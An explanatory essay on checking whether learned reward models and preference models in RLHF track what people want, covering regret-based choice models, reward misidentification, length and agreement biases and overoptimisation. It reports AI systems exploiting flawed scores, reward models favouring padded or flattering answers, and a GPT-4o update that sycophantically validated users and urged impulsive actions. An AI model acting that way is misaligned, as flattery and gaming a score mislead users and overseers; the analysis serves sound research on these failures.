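Tasks that can end at different times cause another problem. Suppose a van gets a reward of −1 for each move except the last, which gets 50. A delivery in 6 moves totals 45, and one in 10 moves totals 41. If an engineer adds 2 to the reward for every move, the totals become 57 and 61, so the slower delivery scores higher. With a large enough bonus for each move, the van would maximize its reward by never arriving. But comparisons between clips of equal length can't detect the change, because it raises both scores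 by the same amount.

When each clip contains only one step, the choices do not show how much the person discounts later rewards. The usual comparisons of single chatbot replies have this problem. A reply that asks a clarifying question may be less useful now but lead to a better answer later. If raters score only the immediate reward, their choices can't show how much immediate usefulness a chatbot should give up for a better answer later.

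The regret model avoids all three problems because regret already reflects later rewards and which actions are best. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of regret-based choices, covering every pair of clips, is enough to identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The proof assumes that people follow the model, as do the results on ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

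With the real participants' choices, the practical difference was smaller than one might expect from these proofs. Reward functions learned under both models produced near-optimal driving even when the researchers used only a tenth of the choices. With even less data, the regret model succeeded more often. However, the researchers had collected some of the data specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without that data, it did worse than moving at random.

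### When an advantage passes for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the summed-reward model often works even if people don't choose by adding up rewards. Suppose people choose by regret, but an engineer fits a number to each step on the assumption that they are adding up rewards. With enough data, the fitted numbers approach the optimal advantage, Q\* − V\*, which is 0 for the best action in a situation and negative for any worse action.

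An engineer who treats the exact advantage as a reward still gets the right behaviour. Taking the best action every time earns 0 in total, and anything else earns less. The advantage is also a form of the potential shaping described earlier, with V\* as the potential, so an agent can learn from it quickly. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead, since the best action always has the highest immediate reward.

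But an advantage does not describe what someone values. Suppose the left turning at a crossroads leads to a point 5 moves from the destination and the right turning to a point 7 moves away. If each move has a reward of −1, turning left has an advantage of 0 and turning right −2. If roadworks then swap where the two turnings lead, a van with the true reward function will turn right, but a van that treats the old advantages as rewards will still turn left. The old advantages worked on the old map because they combined the owner's wish for a short trip with facts about the roads.

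Using the estimated advantage as a reward can also cause problems on the original map when the estimate contains errors. If the highest estimate in every situation is exactly 0, the agent behaves the same as if it always took the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise, it may be able to go round a loop and collect a positive total each time, in which case it will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, it will finish even when it should keep going.

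Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs with raters who chose by regret. The two ways of using the estimate performed differently in 75 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. Adding zero-reward steps after the end of a task brought the highest numbers closer to 0 but did not remove the problem. The researchers therefore warn against taking their results as a reason to trust the summed-reward model.

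The argument has also been applied to chatbots. Engineers usually train a chatbot to maximise the score of its next reply, without adding up scores over a conversation. The same code works whether the score is a reward or an advantage, but an advantage measures how a reply compares with the best available reply at that point. If the score is an advantage, a high score for a reply about a parking fine and a low one for a reply about a divorce would not show which conversation mattered more to the user. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) likewise treats the learned reward as an approximation to the advantage, and relies on the fact that it leads to the same best behaviour. That supports a guidance claim in the setting studied, but not a ranking claim about what people value.

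### What raters believe the agent can do

Regret compares an action with what an ideal agent could achieve, but raters may not expect the agent to be ideal. Suppose a robot can take a road along a cliff or a longer road. The cliff road saves time worth 5 points, but falling off loses 100. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. A rater who thinks the robot has a 10% chance of falling expects the cliff road to lose 5 points overall, so she chooses the longer road. A program built to treat her choice as a judgment about a perfect driver may infer that she doesn't care about time.

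In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), Dandekar and colleagues propose a choice model that includes raters' beliefs about what the agent can do. Raters who assume a perfect agent do not always give the most useful answers. For example, they may prefer a path along the edge of a cliff, when an agent that sometimes slips should stay away from the edge.

Asking raters what they expect the agent to do next takes little effort. Without their answers, a researcher can't tell whether raters chose the slower route because they preferred it or because they were cautious about the agent.

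### Teaching people to choose as the model assumes

Researchers can try to change how people answer so that their answers fit the model, rather than changing the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, 2026) tried three ways to do this with the van game. They showed participants each clip's summed reward or regret, trained participants to calculate one of these, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage choices by summed reward, they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", and to encourage choices by regret, they asked which reflected "better decision-making".

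The two participant counts in the table are for the influenced group and the control group. The last column gives the researchers' own interpretation of how often the learned reward functions produced near-optimal behaviour.

| Method | Intended model | People | Choices closer to the model? | Better learned reward function? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
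| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Summed reward | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 and 10 | No clear difference | Yes |
| Rewording | Summed reward | 9 and 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

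Training people to choose by summed reward made their choices fit the summed-reward model better, but the reward function learned from those choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to problems with recovering a reward function from summed-reward choices. Making people's choices fit a model better therefore doesn't help if the model discards the information an engineer needs.

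Training to use regret did not carry over to a new game with spaceships, perhaps because participants were tired. Those trained to use regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained to use summed reward. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already chose largely by regret. The groups were small, and the statistical tests treated choices by the same person as independent, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

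In a version of the van game with random tunnels, the researchers also asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to judge the reward in the clip plus the position it reached, including any luck. Instead, the question moved people's choices significantly towards the regret model. Researchers who reword a question therefore have to measure how the new wording affects people's choices.

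This raises the concern that such methods change people's preferences instead of measuring them better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they aim to change how people express their reward function, not the reward function itself. This reply is convincing in the van game because the researchers had told every participant what each event was worth. They could therefore check whether the new answers led to a reward function that worked better by that standard, and the answers usually did.

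Outside the laboratory, nobody has the true reward function to check against. Raters trained to ignore where a conversation is heading may express the same preferences in a form that the company's algorithm can use, or they may stop reporting something they care about. Their answers are also poor evidence of how untrained people respond, so a claim about how people respond should mention the training if it relies on those answers. To test whether the training helped, a company could build one system from trained raters' answers and another from ordinary answers, then ask raters a neutral question comparing how the two systems behave.

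Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe human judgments in RLHF as closer to survey measurements than to observations of stable preferences. They cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train a system, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm.

### Which wrong assumptions are safe

No choice model will be exactly right, so it would be useful to know which errors matter. Skalse and Abate (2024) study this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, though for programs that learn from observed behaviour rather than from comparisons between clips. They ask when a program with a wrong model of the person is still guaranteed to learn a reward function that ranks the right behaviour as best, and when it is guaranteed to meet the stricter standard of ranking all possible policies correctly.

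One common model assumes that people take an action more often the higher its expected total reward. A program using this model will learn the best behaviour if, in each situation, people take every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, however they divide their other choices. Suppose someone prefers route A to B and B to C, but out of habit takes A on 60% of days, C on 25% and B on 15%. The program correctly learns that A is best, but it ranks C above B, so it will recommend C instead of B if A closes.

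This model still guarantees a correct ranking of all policies if it has the wrong value for how consistently people choose, but not if it is wrong in any other way. A wrong value for consistency multiplies all the rewards by the same positive number and leaves their order unchanged. A related model, which assumes that people balance reward against variety in their behaviour, tolerates only a wrong weight on variety. A model that assumes people always act optimally tolerates no error.

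Skalse and Abate also prove that even a tiny error about how much people discount later rewards, or about what their actions lead to, removes the guarantee for all three models. The learned reward function can then be very far from the true one because of potential shaping. A program that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 cannot distinguish between reward functions that differ only by shaping with that factor. If the true factor is 0.98, the shaping no longer cancels out and leaves a difference of 0.01 times the potential at each step. That is 10 points if the potential is 1,000, and the behaviour does not limit how large the potential can be.

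These are worst-case results. A program that favours small rewards may do much better, and Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study in which reducing the error in the model of the person also reduced the error in the learned reward. But a researcher can't assume that a nearly correct model of the person gives a nearly correct reward function. An IRL paper that makes a ranking claim should at least report whether its conclusions hold under other plausible discount factors and other assumptions about what the person expected to happen.

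### Running the check

To check a choice model, researchers can fit several competing models to the same responses. These could include one based on summed reward, one based on regret, and one that allows for raters' beliefs about the agent. Researchers should then test how well each model predicts the answers of people whose responses they did not use for fitting.

Predicting more clip comparisons is not enough to show whether people choose by summed reward or by regret. If they choose by regret, a flexible summed-reward model can still predict their choices perfectly by learning the advantage in place of the reward. Knox and colleagues could distinguish the two models in 2022 only because they already knew the reward function. When the reward function is unknown, researchers need a second kind of question, one for which the fitted reward functions predict different answers.

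In the van game, researchers could ask people to compare complete deliveries of different lengths. A reward function that wrongly gives a bonus for every move will predict that people prefer longer deliveries. Researchers could also swap where two turnings lead, show people the new map and ask which way the van should go. A reward function that is actually an advantage function will tend to predict that people will still choose the old turning.

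Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers that follow different choice models. Researchers could ask one group which clip had the better outcome and another which showed the better decision. The first group should say that a winning lottery ticket beats a losing one, and the second that it was better not to buy a ticket. A single reward function should predict both sets of answers, with summed reward as the choice model for the first and regret for the second.

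People's consistency limits how well any model can predict their answers, so researchers should repeat some of the new questions to measure it. If one fitted reward function predicts the new answers nearly as well as people's repeated answers do, a ranking claim has real support. If the rival models all predict the new answers equally well, the choice between them probably matters little for questions of that kind. If they all predict them badly, the study supports only a response claim about the original comparisons, however accurately its model predicts those comparisons.

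## Checking whether the learned score tracks something else

A model can also predict people's choices by following a feature that correlates with what they want. Suppose Ana always picks thrillers over documentaries, and 90% of thrillers have dark posters but only 10% of documentaries do. A model that always picks the film with the darker poster, and guesses when the posters are equally dark, will predict 90% of her choices. It is always wrong when a thriller with a bright poster is paired with a documentary with a dark one, but this happens in only 1% of pairs.

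To find out what the model has learned, the engineers can list the features that correlated with Ana's choices, build many pairs in which these features favor different options, and check which feature the score tracks. This is one way to collect the discriminant evidence that Campbell and Fiske asked for.

### Swapping a value and a surface feature

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to test whether language models learn people's values or more superficial preferences. A model reads a list of choices by one user, who always picks the option that combines a certain value with a certain surface feature. The model then predicts which of two new options the user would choose, where one has the value without the feature and the other has the feature without the value.

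The values include the philosopher W. D. Ross's duties, such as not harming others, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's social values, such as tradition. The surface features are 20 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address, which crowdworkers had rated as fairly shallow. In one item, "user3760" is choosing an AI assistant for legal work.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
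| Examples, where the user always picks the first option | Avoids harm and gives frequent updates | Corrects past errors and gives updates only when necessary |
| Test question | Avoids harm and gives updates only when necessary | Corrects errors and gives frequent updates |

A model that predicts the first option in the test question has followed the value, and one that predicts the second has followed the surface feature. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked each of nine models 12,000 such questions. On average, the models followed the value 30% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and individual models ranged from 23% to 40%.

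In a follow-up on a smaller sample, the researchers told the models to follow the user's underlying values if they conflicted with shallow preferences. This raised the average only to 33%. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

### What the 30% shows

The examples don't show which option user3760 would pick in the test, because she would make the same choices in them whether she cares about avoiding harm or only wants frequent updates. However many examples the model reads, the odds between these two explanations therefore do not change. The results fit this, since the models followed the value about equally often after a handful of examples, 20 or 40.

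The 30% therefore mostly reflects the models' priors about people, and those priors may be reasonable. Suppose 70% of real users who made the same choices as user3760 cared mainly about the updates. A model that always predicted the second option, which is the best prediction in this case, would be right about 70% of these users but score zero on the benchmark. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw score.

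Nobody can check which prediction is right, because the users are invented. The abstract describes the examples as "human preference data", but a program combined the values and features, and a language model wrote the options. Real people checked the materials and, when told which value a user preferred, predicted the matching choice 91% of the time. But those options had not been swapped, so no surface feature competed with the value. The researchers do not report how people do on the main task, so it is unclear whether they would score much above 30%.

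The low score after explicit instructions is more informative, because the instructions specify which kind of reason should take priority. The models may have failed to work out which value the user held. They may also have disagreed about what counts as a value. In the legal item, one option user3760 picks promises regular updates and adds that "This transparency may help anticipate and prevent any potential issues". A reader could fairly conclude either that she wants updates because they prevent harm or that she values transparency.

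The models also learned about each user from a prompt, whereas a reward model learns through training. The nine models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the score may not apply to current ones. The public benchmark would be easy to rerun on newer models.

These data show that nine older models tended to follow surface features when the evidence was evenly balanced, but not that models trained on people's choices miss people's values. The design is still valuable, and it would be more informative if real users made the swapped choices themselves.

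### When the right answer is known

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, avoided the problem of unknown users by simulating the preferences. For each of three robot tasks, they used a true reward function to label 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a simulated robot to maximise the learned reward.

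| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front. Suppose a spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth is at position 10, and one 10 cm behind it is at position −10. In the training data, lower numbers usually meant the spoon was closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favour lower numbers instead of numbers close to zero, so it gave its best scores to a spoon moving behind the patient's head.

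The learned rewards were higher for the failed behaviour than for the behaviour of a robot trained on the true reward, so the fault lay in the reward models, not the robots' training. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares such mistakes to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program may learn to run right instead of collecting the coin.

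Removing features unrelated to the true reward, such as the speed of the robot's joints, greatly improved reaching. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position does matter and the reward model had used it in the wrong way. An engineer who checked only for irrelevant features would have missed this mistake. Scoring a few clips with the spoon behind the head would have revealed it before any robot maximised the reward.

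Accuracy was a poor guide to these problems. Tien and colleagues found that one reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. Some kinds of simulated rater error sharply reduced the robot's performance without lowering accuracy. The results aren't evidence about real people's preferences, but they show that a reward model can pass the usual test and still have learned the wrong thing.

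### Length and agreement in reward models

Engineers can run the same kind of check on a reward model for chatbots by changing one feature of an answer. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths questions. For each question they used a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that was nearly three times as long. A reward model that tracks correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

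None of the five models reliably preferred correct answers regardless of length. The oldest, built by the open-source project OpenAssistant, picked the correct answer no more often than chance when both answers were of normal length, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to avoid rewarding length, and may have overcorrected.

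A correlation between length and score would not have shown this. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the newer reward models, still tended to score longer answers higher on RewardBench 2, with a correlation of 0.27. But longer answers in that benchmark may often be better, so only the comparison that holds correctness fixed shows the effect of padding.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user. For each reward model, they chose questions it got right when the user gave no opinion, then added the user's answer to the prompt. A reward model that tracked only correctness would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second.

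| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

The last of these led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues wrote their paper, so a reward model can do well on a test of correctness and still favor a mistaken user's answer almost a third of the time. But the first column probably overstates how much of this is sycophancy. The OpenAssistant model switched away from a correct answer in 40% of cases even when the user had endorsed that answer, which a bias toward agreement can't explain. Some of its switches may happen with any change to the prompt, and replacing the user's opinion with a neutral sentence would show how many.

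Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the effect of length on the score by subtracting the pattern of activity inside each network that separated padded from concise answers. This reduced the effect with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. The same method failed for agreement with users, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong opinions without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. That is understandable, since users are often right and their opinions are evidence about the answer.

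### Why disagreement with raters is not enough

When a reward model often disagrees with raters, the cause may be noise in their labels rather than the model having learned something else. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied an OpenAssistant reward model trained partly on the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. In 26% of pairs, the model scored the answer the crowdworker had rejected higher. Revel and colleagues call this "alignment resistance".

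The 26% in the abstract is a share of all 160,800 pairs, although the phrase "portions of the dataset where LM-labelers disagreed with human preferences" sounds like it describes a subset of difficult pairs. The reward model had trained on all of these pairs, so its 74% accuracy was on comparisons it had already seen. An earlier version that had not trained on them was 57% accurate.

That is not surprising, since researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of a sample of such comparisons. Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, label the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Its labels showed no difference between the answers in 73% of pairs. In the rest, its labels usually matched the crowdworker's choice when the reward model had ranked the pair correctly both before and after training, but usually matched the reward model's ranking when that ranking had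 been wrong both times. Some of the 26% may therefore be pairs where the crowdworker made a mistake or had no clear preference. The two models could also share a bias.

Other results in the paper are better evidence about what the score tracks. Training increased the reward associated with harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and reduced the reward associated with eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The researchers also ran a discriminant check, using a language model to change the tone of about 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. This had a fairly small effect, lowering accuracy from 74% to 71%, partly because answers that sounded more positive gained an advantage.

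Whether a score passes a check can also depend on the data. The reward model ArmoRM computes 19 named scores, such as "helpfulness" and "safety", and combines them into one. An audit tested whether each of the 19 was higher for the answer that people preferred. Only one passed on 800 pairs from the dataset of Bai and colleagues, but 17 passed on RewardBench, a predecessor of RewardBench 2, and 18 passed on another dataset, HelpSteer2.

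According to the audit's summary, only one score beat chance on the first dataset, but the bar was 65% accuracy. At least three other scores reached between 57% and 61%, which is above chance for 800 pairs. The helpfulness score reached only 43%, but the audit mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness, and crowdworkers had ranked answers in partly opposite orders for the two. The audit also used the first 800 pairs instead of a random sample, so the mix may be uneven. Low accuracy on such data does not show that the helpfulness score measures something else.

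HelpSteer2 allows a more precise test because people rated each answer separately on five qualities. The audit picked pairs that differed clearly in one quality and little in the others. The verbosity score was right on 95% of the pairs that differed in verbosity, compared with 39% on the first dataset. On pairs that differed in helpfulness, the helpfulness score was right 67% of the time, the safety score 71% and the engagement score 72%. These gaps are small for a sample of about 200 pairs. But an engineer could not rely on the helpfulness score to measure helpfulness specifically, since the safety and engagement scores predict it at least as well.

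### Taste or bias

People may really prefer longer or more agreeable answers, in which case a reward model that favours such answers has learned their preferences correctly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a rule favouring longer answers matches about 57% of people's choices in both PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. It also cites evidence that matching the user's beliefs is one of the best predictors of which answer people choose.

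Adding such features can make a reward model more accurate. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models four extra features of each answer: its length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, performance rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. This strengthens a response claim about these raters, but it does not show whether they cared about length or only tended to choose answers that happened to be long.

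Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, come closer to separating taste from bias because they showed the altered answers to people as well as models. They had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, vaguer, more flattering, more list-like or heavier on jargon. They then rewrote each answer again without the feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models.

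The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs, but the rate varied by feature. For vagueness and jargon it was above 50%, which is worse than chance. For lists it was about 13%, and both the reward models and people chose the list about nine times in ten. The reward models therefore seem to have learned people's preference for lists, but their preference for jargon looks like a bias.

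Flattery is harder to classify. Reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on about 41% of pairs. The models and people must often have favoured flattery on different questions, so similar overall rates do not show that a reward model has learned when people like to be agreed with.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also trained the reward models to disfavour each feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but it rose from 13% to 17% for lists and from 41% to 44% for flattery. Correcting a supposed bias that people share can thus make a reward model worse at predicting their preferences. Similarly, in *Reward Bias Substitution*, two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

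These participants had to justify their choices in writing, which may have made them more critical of padding than someone who glances at two answers and picks one. They also did not know that the longer version added nothing. Someone may choose a long answer because she enjoys detail, or because she assumes it contains more information, much as Ana chose *Lantern* because she thought it was a comedy. Two tests would help distinguish these explanations.

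| Explanation | People compare answers with the same content | People also learn that the extra text adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| People like long answers | They choose the longer one | They still choose the longer one |
| People treat length as a sign of quality | They often choose the longer one | They stop choosing it |
| Only the reward model favours length | They do not favour the longer one | They do not favour the longer one |

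In the first case, a reward model that favours length is consistent with a ranking claim. In the second, it may still predict what uninformed raters choose, but its scores reflect their beliefs rather than their preferences. In the third, even the response claim fails for answers that differ only in padding. Researchers should run both tests on several kinds of prompt, because the same person may want a long explanation of a diagnosis and a short answer about a train time.

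People may also like an answer at first and change their minds later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model try to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that the changes had weakened the main reward signal. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had felt the model was slightly "off", but OpenAI released it after positive results from trials with users.

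The episode suggests that immediate approval can differ from later judgment. It is weaker evidence that individual users changed their minds, because the people who complained may not be the people who clicked thumbs-up. OpenAI could test this by showing users answers they had approved a week earlier, telling them what was wrong or exaggerated, and asking whether they would still want answers like these.

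## Checking new situations and heavy optimisation

Users' clicks on one version of GPT-4o are weak evidence of how much they will like a later version trained to get more clicks. Any learned score has this problem when engineers use it to search for high-scoring behaviour, because the search finds behaviour that was rare or absent in the data. The same may happen when the film service searches its whole catalogue. A guidance claim therefore needs evidence from cases where the score was used to guide behaviour.

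Engineers can test a score in increasingly demanding ways. They can try it on new people and tasks, use it to pick the best of several answers, train a model to maximise it, and train a new agent on a frozen copy of it.

### New people and new tasks

Ouyang and colleagues tested their reward model on new people by leaving groups of labelers out of training. Stiennon and colleagues tested a new task, using models trained on Reddit posts to summarise news articles. Labelers rated the larger model's summaries almost as highly as those of a model of the same size trained on news, even though its summaries were only about half as long. This result extends the guidance claim to news, at least for labelers with the same training.

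The researchers also asked labelers to improve summaries with very small edits. A separate group of people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher almost as often, 82.8% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the trained models wrote summaries of the longest allowed length. Labelers also tended to prefer longer summaries, so the reward model's bias toward length is probably only part of the cause. Still, a bias that affects a minority of comparisons can affect nearly every answer once a model is trained on the reward model's score.

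### Picking the best of N answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate N answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers are excellent and worth 10 to the user, and nearly all the others are ordinary and worth 5. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. But one answer in 1,000 is worthless because it contains an impressive made-up statistic, and the reward model scores it 12. Given two random answers that differ in value, this reward model scores the better one higher 98.9% of the time.

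The chance that at least one of N answers contains a made-up statistic is 1 − 0.999ᴺ. If one does, it wins.

| N | Chance of keeping a worthless answer | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 11.3 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 12.0 | 0.0 |

The true worth peaks at about 9.5 when N is around 38. With 1,000 answers, the user would be better off with one picked at random. The average score rises throughout, so an engineer who watches only the score will see steady improvement.

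Not every kind of error does this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the true worth plus independent random noise, with both following a bell curve. The share of any gain in the score that is real is then:

variance of true worth / (variance of true worth + variance of noise)

If this share is 80%, picking high-scoring answers improves quality by less than the scores indicate, but it never makes the answers worse. For answers to get worse, the score usually has to be more wrong about unusual answers than about ordinary ones. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so a reward model learns to reward length and keeps doing so far beyond the point where it helps.

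### Training against the score

Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that too much training against a reward model makes summaries worse. They trained several summarisers with different penalties for drifting from the starting model, then asked labelers to compare the summaries with ones written by the people who wrote the posts. Light training improved the summaries, but with heavy training the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. One sample that OpenAI published, apparently from a model trained too heavily, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The experiment used an earlier version of the reward model, so it does not show that the final summarisers were trained too heavily.

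Measuring such curves precisely takes a great many human judgments. Gao and colleagues therefore let a large reward model, the one from the InstructGPT project, stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and used the large one to measure the true score. They express how far a language model has moved from its starting point as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gain in true score was close to:

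best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-N formula, the true score peaks when d is α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. In the other formula, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

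Best-of-N loses its gain more slowly than the invented example suggests, because d grows very slowly with N. If the peak came at N = 100, the formula implies that the whole gain would disappear only once engineers sampled about five million answers per prompt.

The gap between the learned score and the true score widened as optimisation continued. Larger reward models and more comparisons narrowed it, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its true score peaked at about the same distance from the starting model. Penalising the model for drifting from that starting point had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

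These curves probably understate the problem when people are the judges instead of a large reward model. The large and small reward models came from the same family and may share mistakes that a person would not make. Gao and colleagues also point out that their design leaves out any mismatch between what raters choose and what they want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports over-optimisation even in methods that train a chatbot directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of people's.

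### When a more accurate score teaches more slowly

If a model trained on a score barely improves, the score may still be accurate. Suppose a language model usually writes one of three answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, correctly ranked from worst to best. The reward model's scores differ widely only between answers that the language model almost never writes. The further an answer's score is above the average, the more reinforcement learning raises its probability, so training on these scores changes very little. A cruder reward model might score the same answers 0, 0.9 and 0.8. It ranks the best two in the wrong order, but training quickly makes the language model less likely to write the worst.

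Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this can happen at any level of accuracy. The effect depends on the variance of the scores across the answers the language model is likely to write. When this variance falls a thousandfold, their lower limit on the training time rises tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified learner, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower by any factor than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong.

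In their experiments, the reward model ArmoRM supplied the true score. The researchers made a copy that was perfectly accurate, in that it ranked all answers identically, but moved most of the scores closer together. A language model trained on this copy improved more slowly than models trained on reward models that judged the language model's answers correctly about 59% to 66% of the time. Over the first few passes through the data, training on some of the less accurate reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM itself.

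After one pass, the improvement in true score had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including the squeezed copy, so it is no reason to prefer inaccurate ones. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model for one language model was not always the best for another, which may help explain why some reward models with high RewardBench 2 scores produced so little improvement.

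The theorems are about the speed of training, not where it ends up. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and some began to make the answers worse. Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so speed is irrelevant there and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. A disappointing training run is therefore weak evidence against a ranking claim. A successful one supports a guidance claim about the trained model, but it doesn't show that the reward model ranks answers correctly.

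Razin and colleagues also show why engineers should measure a reward model's accuracy on answers from the language model they plan to train. One reward model was right on 76% of answer pairs from a standard dataset but only 59% of pairs from the language model.

### Comparing benchmark scores with use

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness when each user wants something different. Each of the 2,830 questions came from a different user, with a list of points that the user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that covered the points and one that avoided them. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher. The best one tested was right 76% of the time in its strongest subject area.

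In the main test, the reward models had no information about the user beyond the question, so they could succeed only where the user's wishes overlapped with what people generally like, or where the first answer was better overall. Annotators rated the first answers somewhat more helpful in general, but the difference in covering the user's points was much larger.

The researchers then used six reward models both to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model and to train that model. A larger language model scored how well the resulting answers covered each user's points, from 0 to 1. The figures below are averages over three subject areas.

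| Reward model | Accuracy | Best of 16 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (small model alone) | – | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.22 | 0.33 |

The most accurate reward model came first in both uses, but the least accurate came second. Picking the best of 16 responses improved on the small model in all 18 combinations of reward model and subject area. Training produced the largest improvements, but it made the model worse in seven of the 18 combinations. The researchers trained without a penalty for drifting from the original model, so these failures may be less common in ordinary practice.

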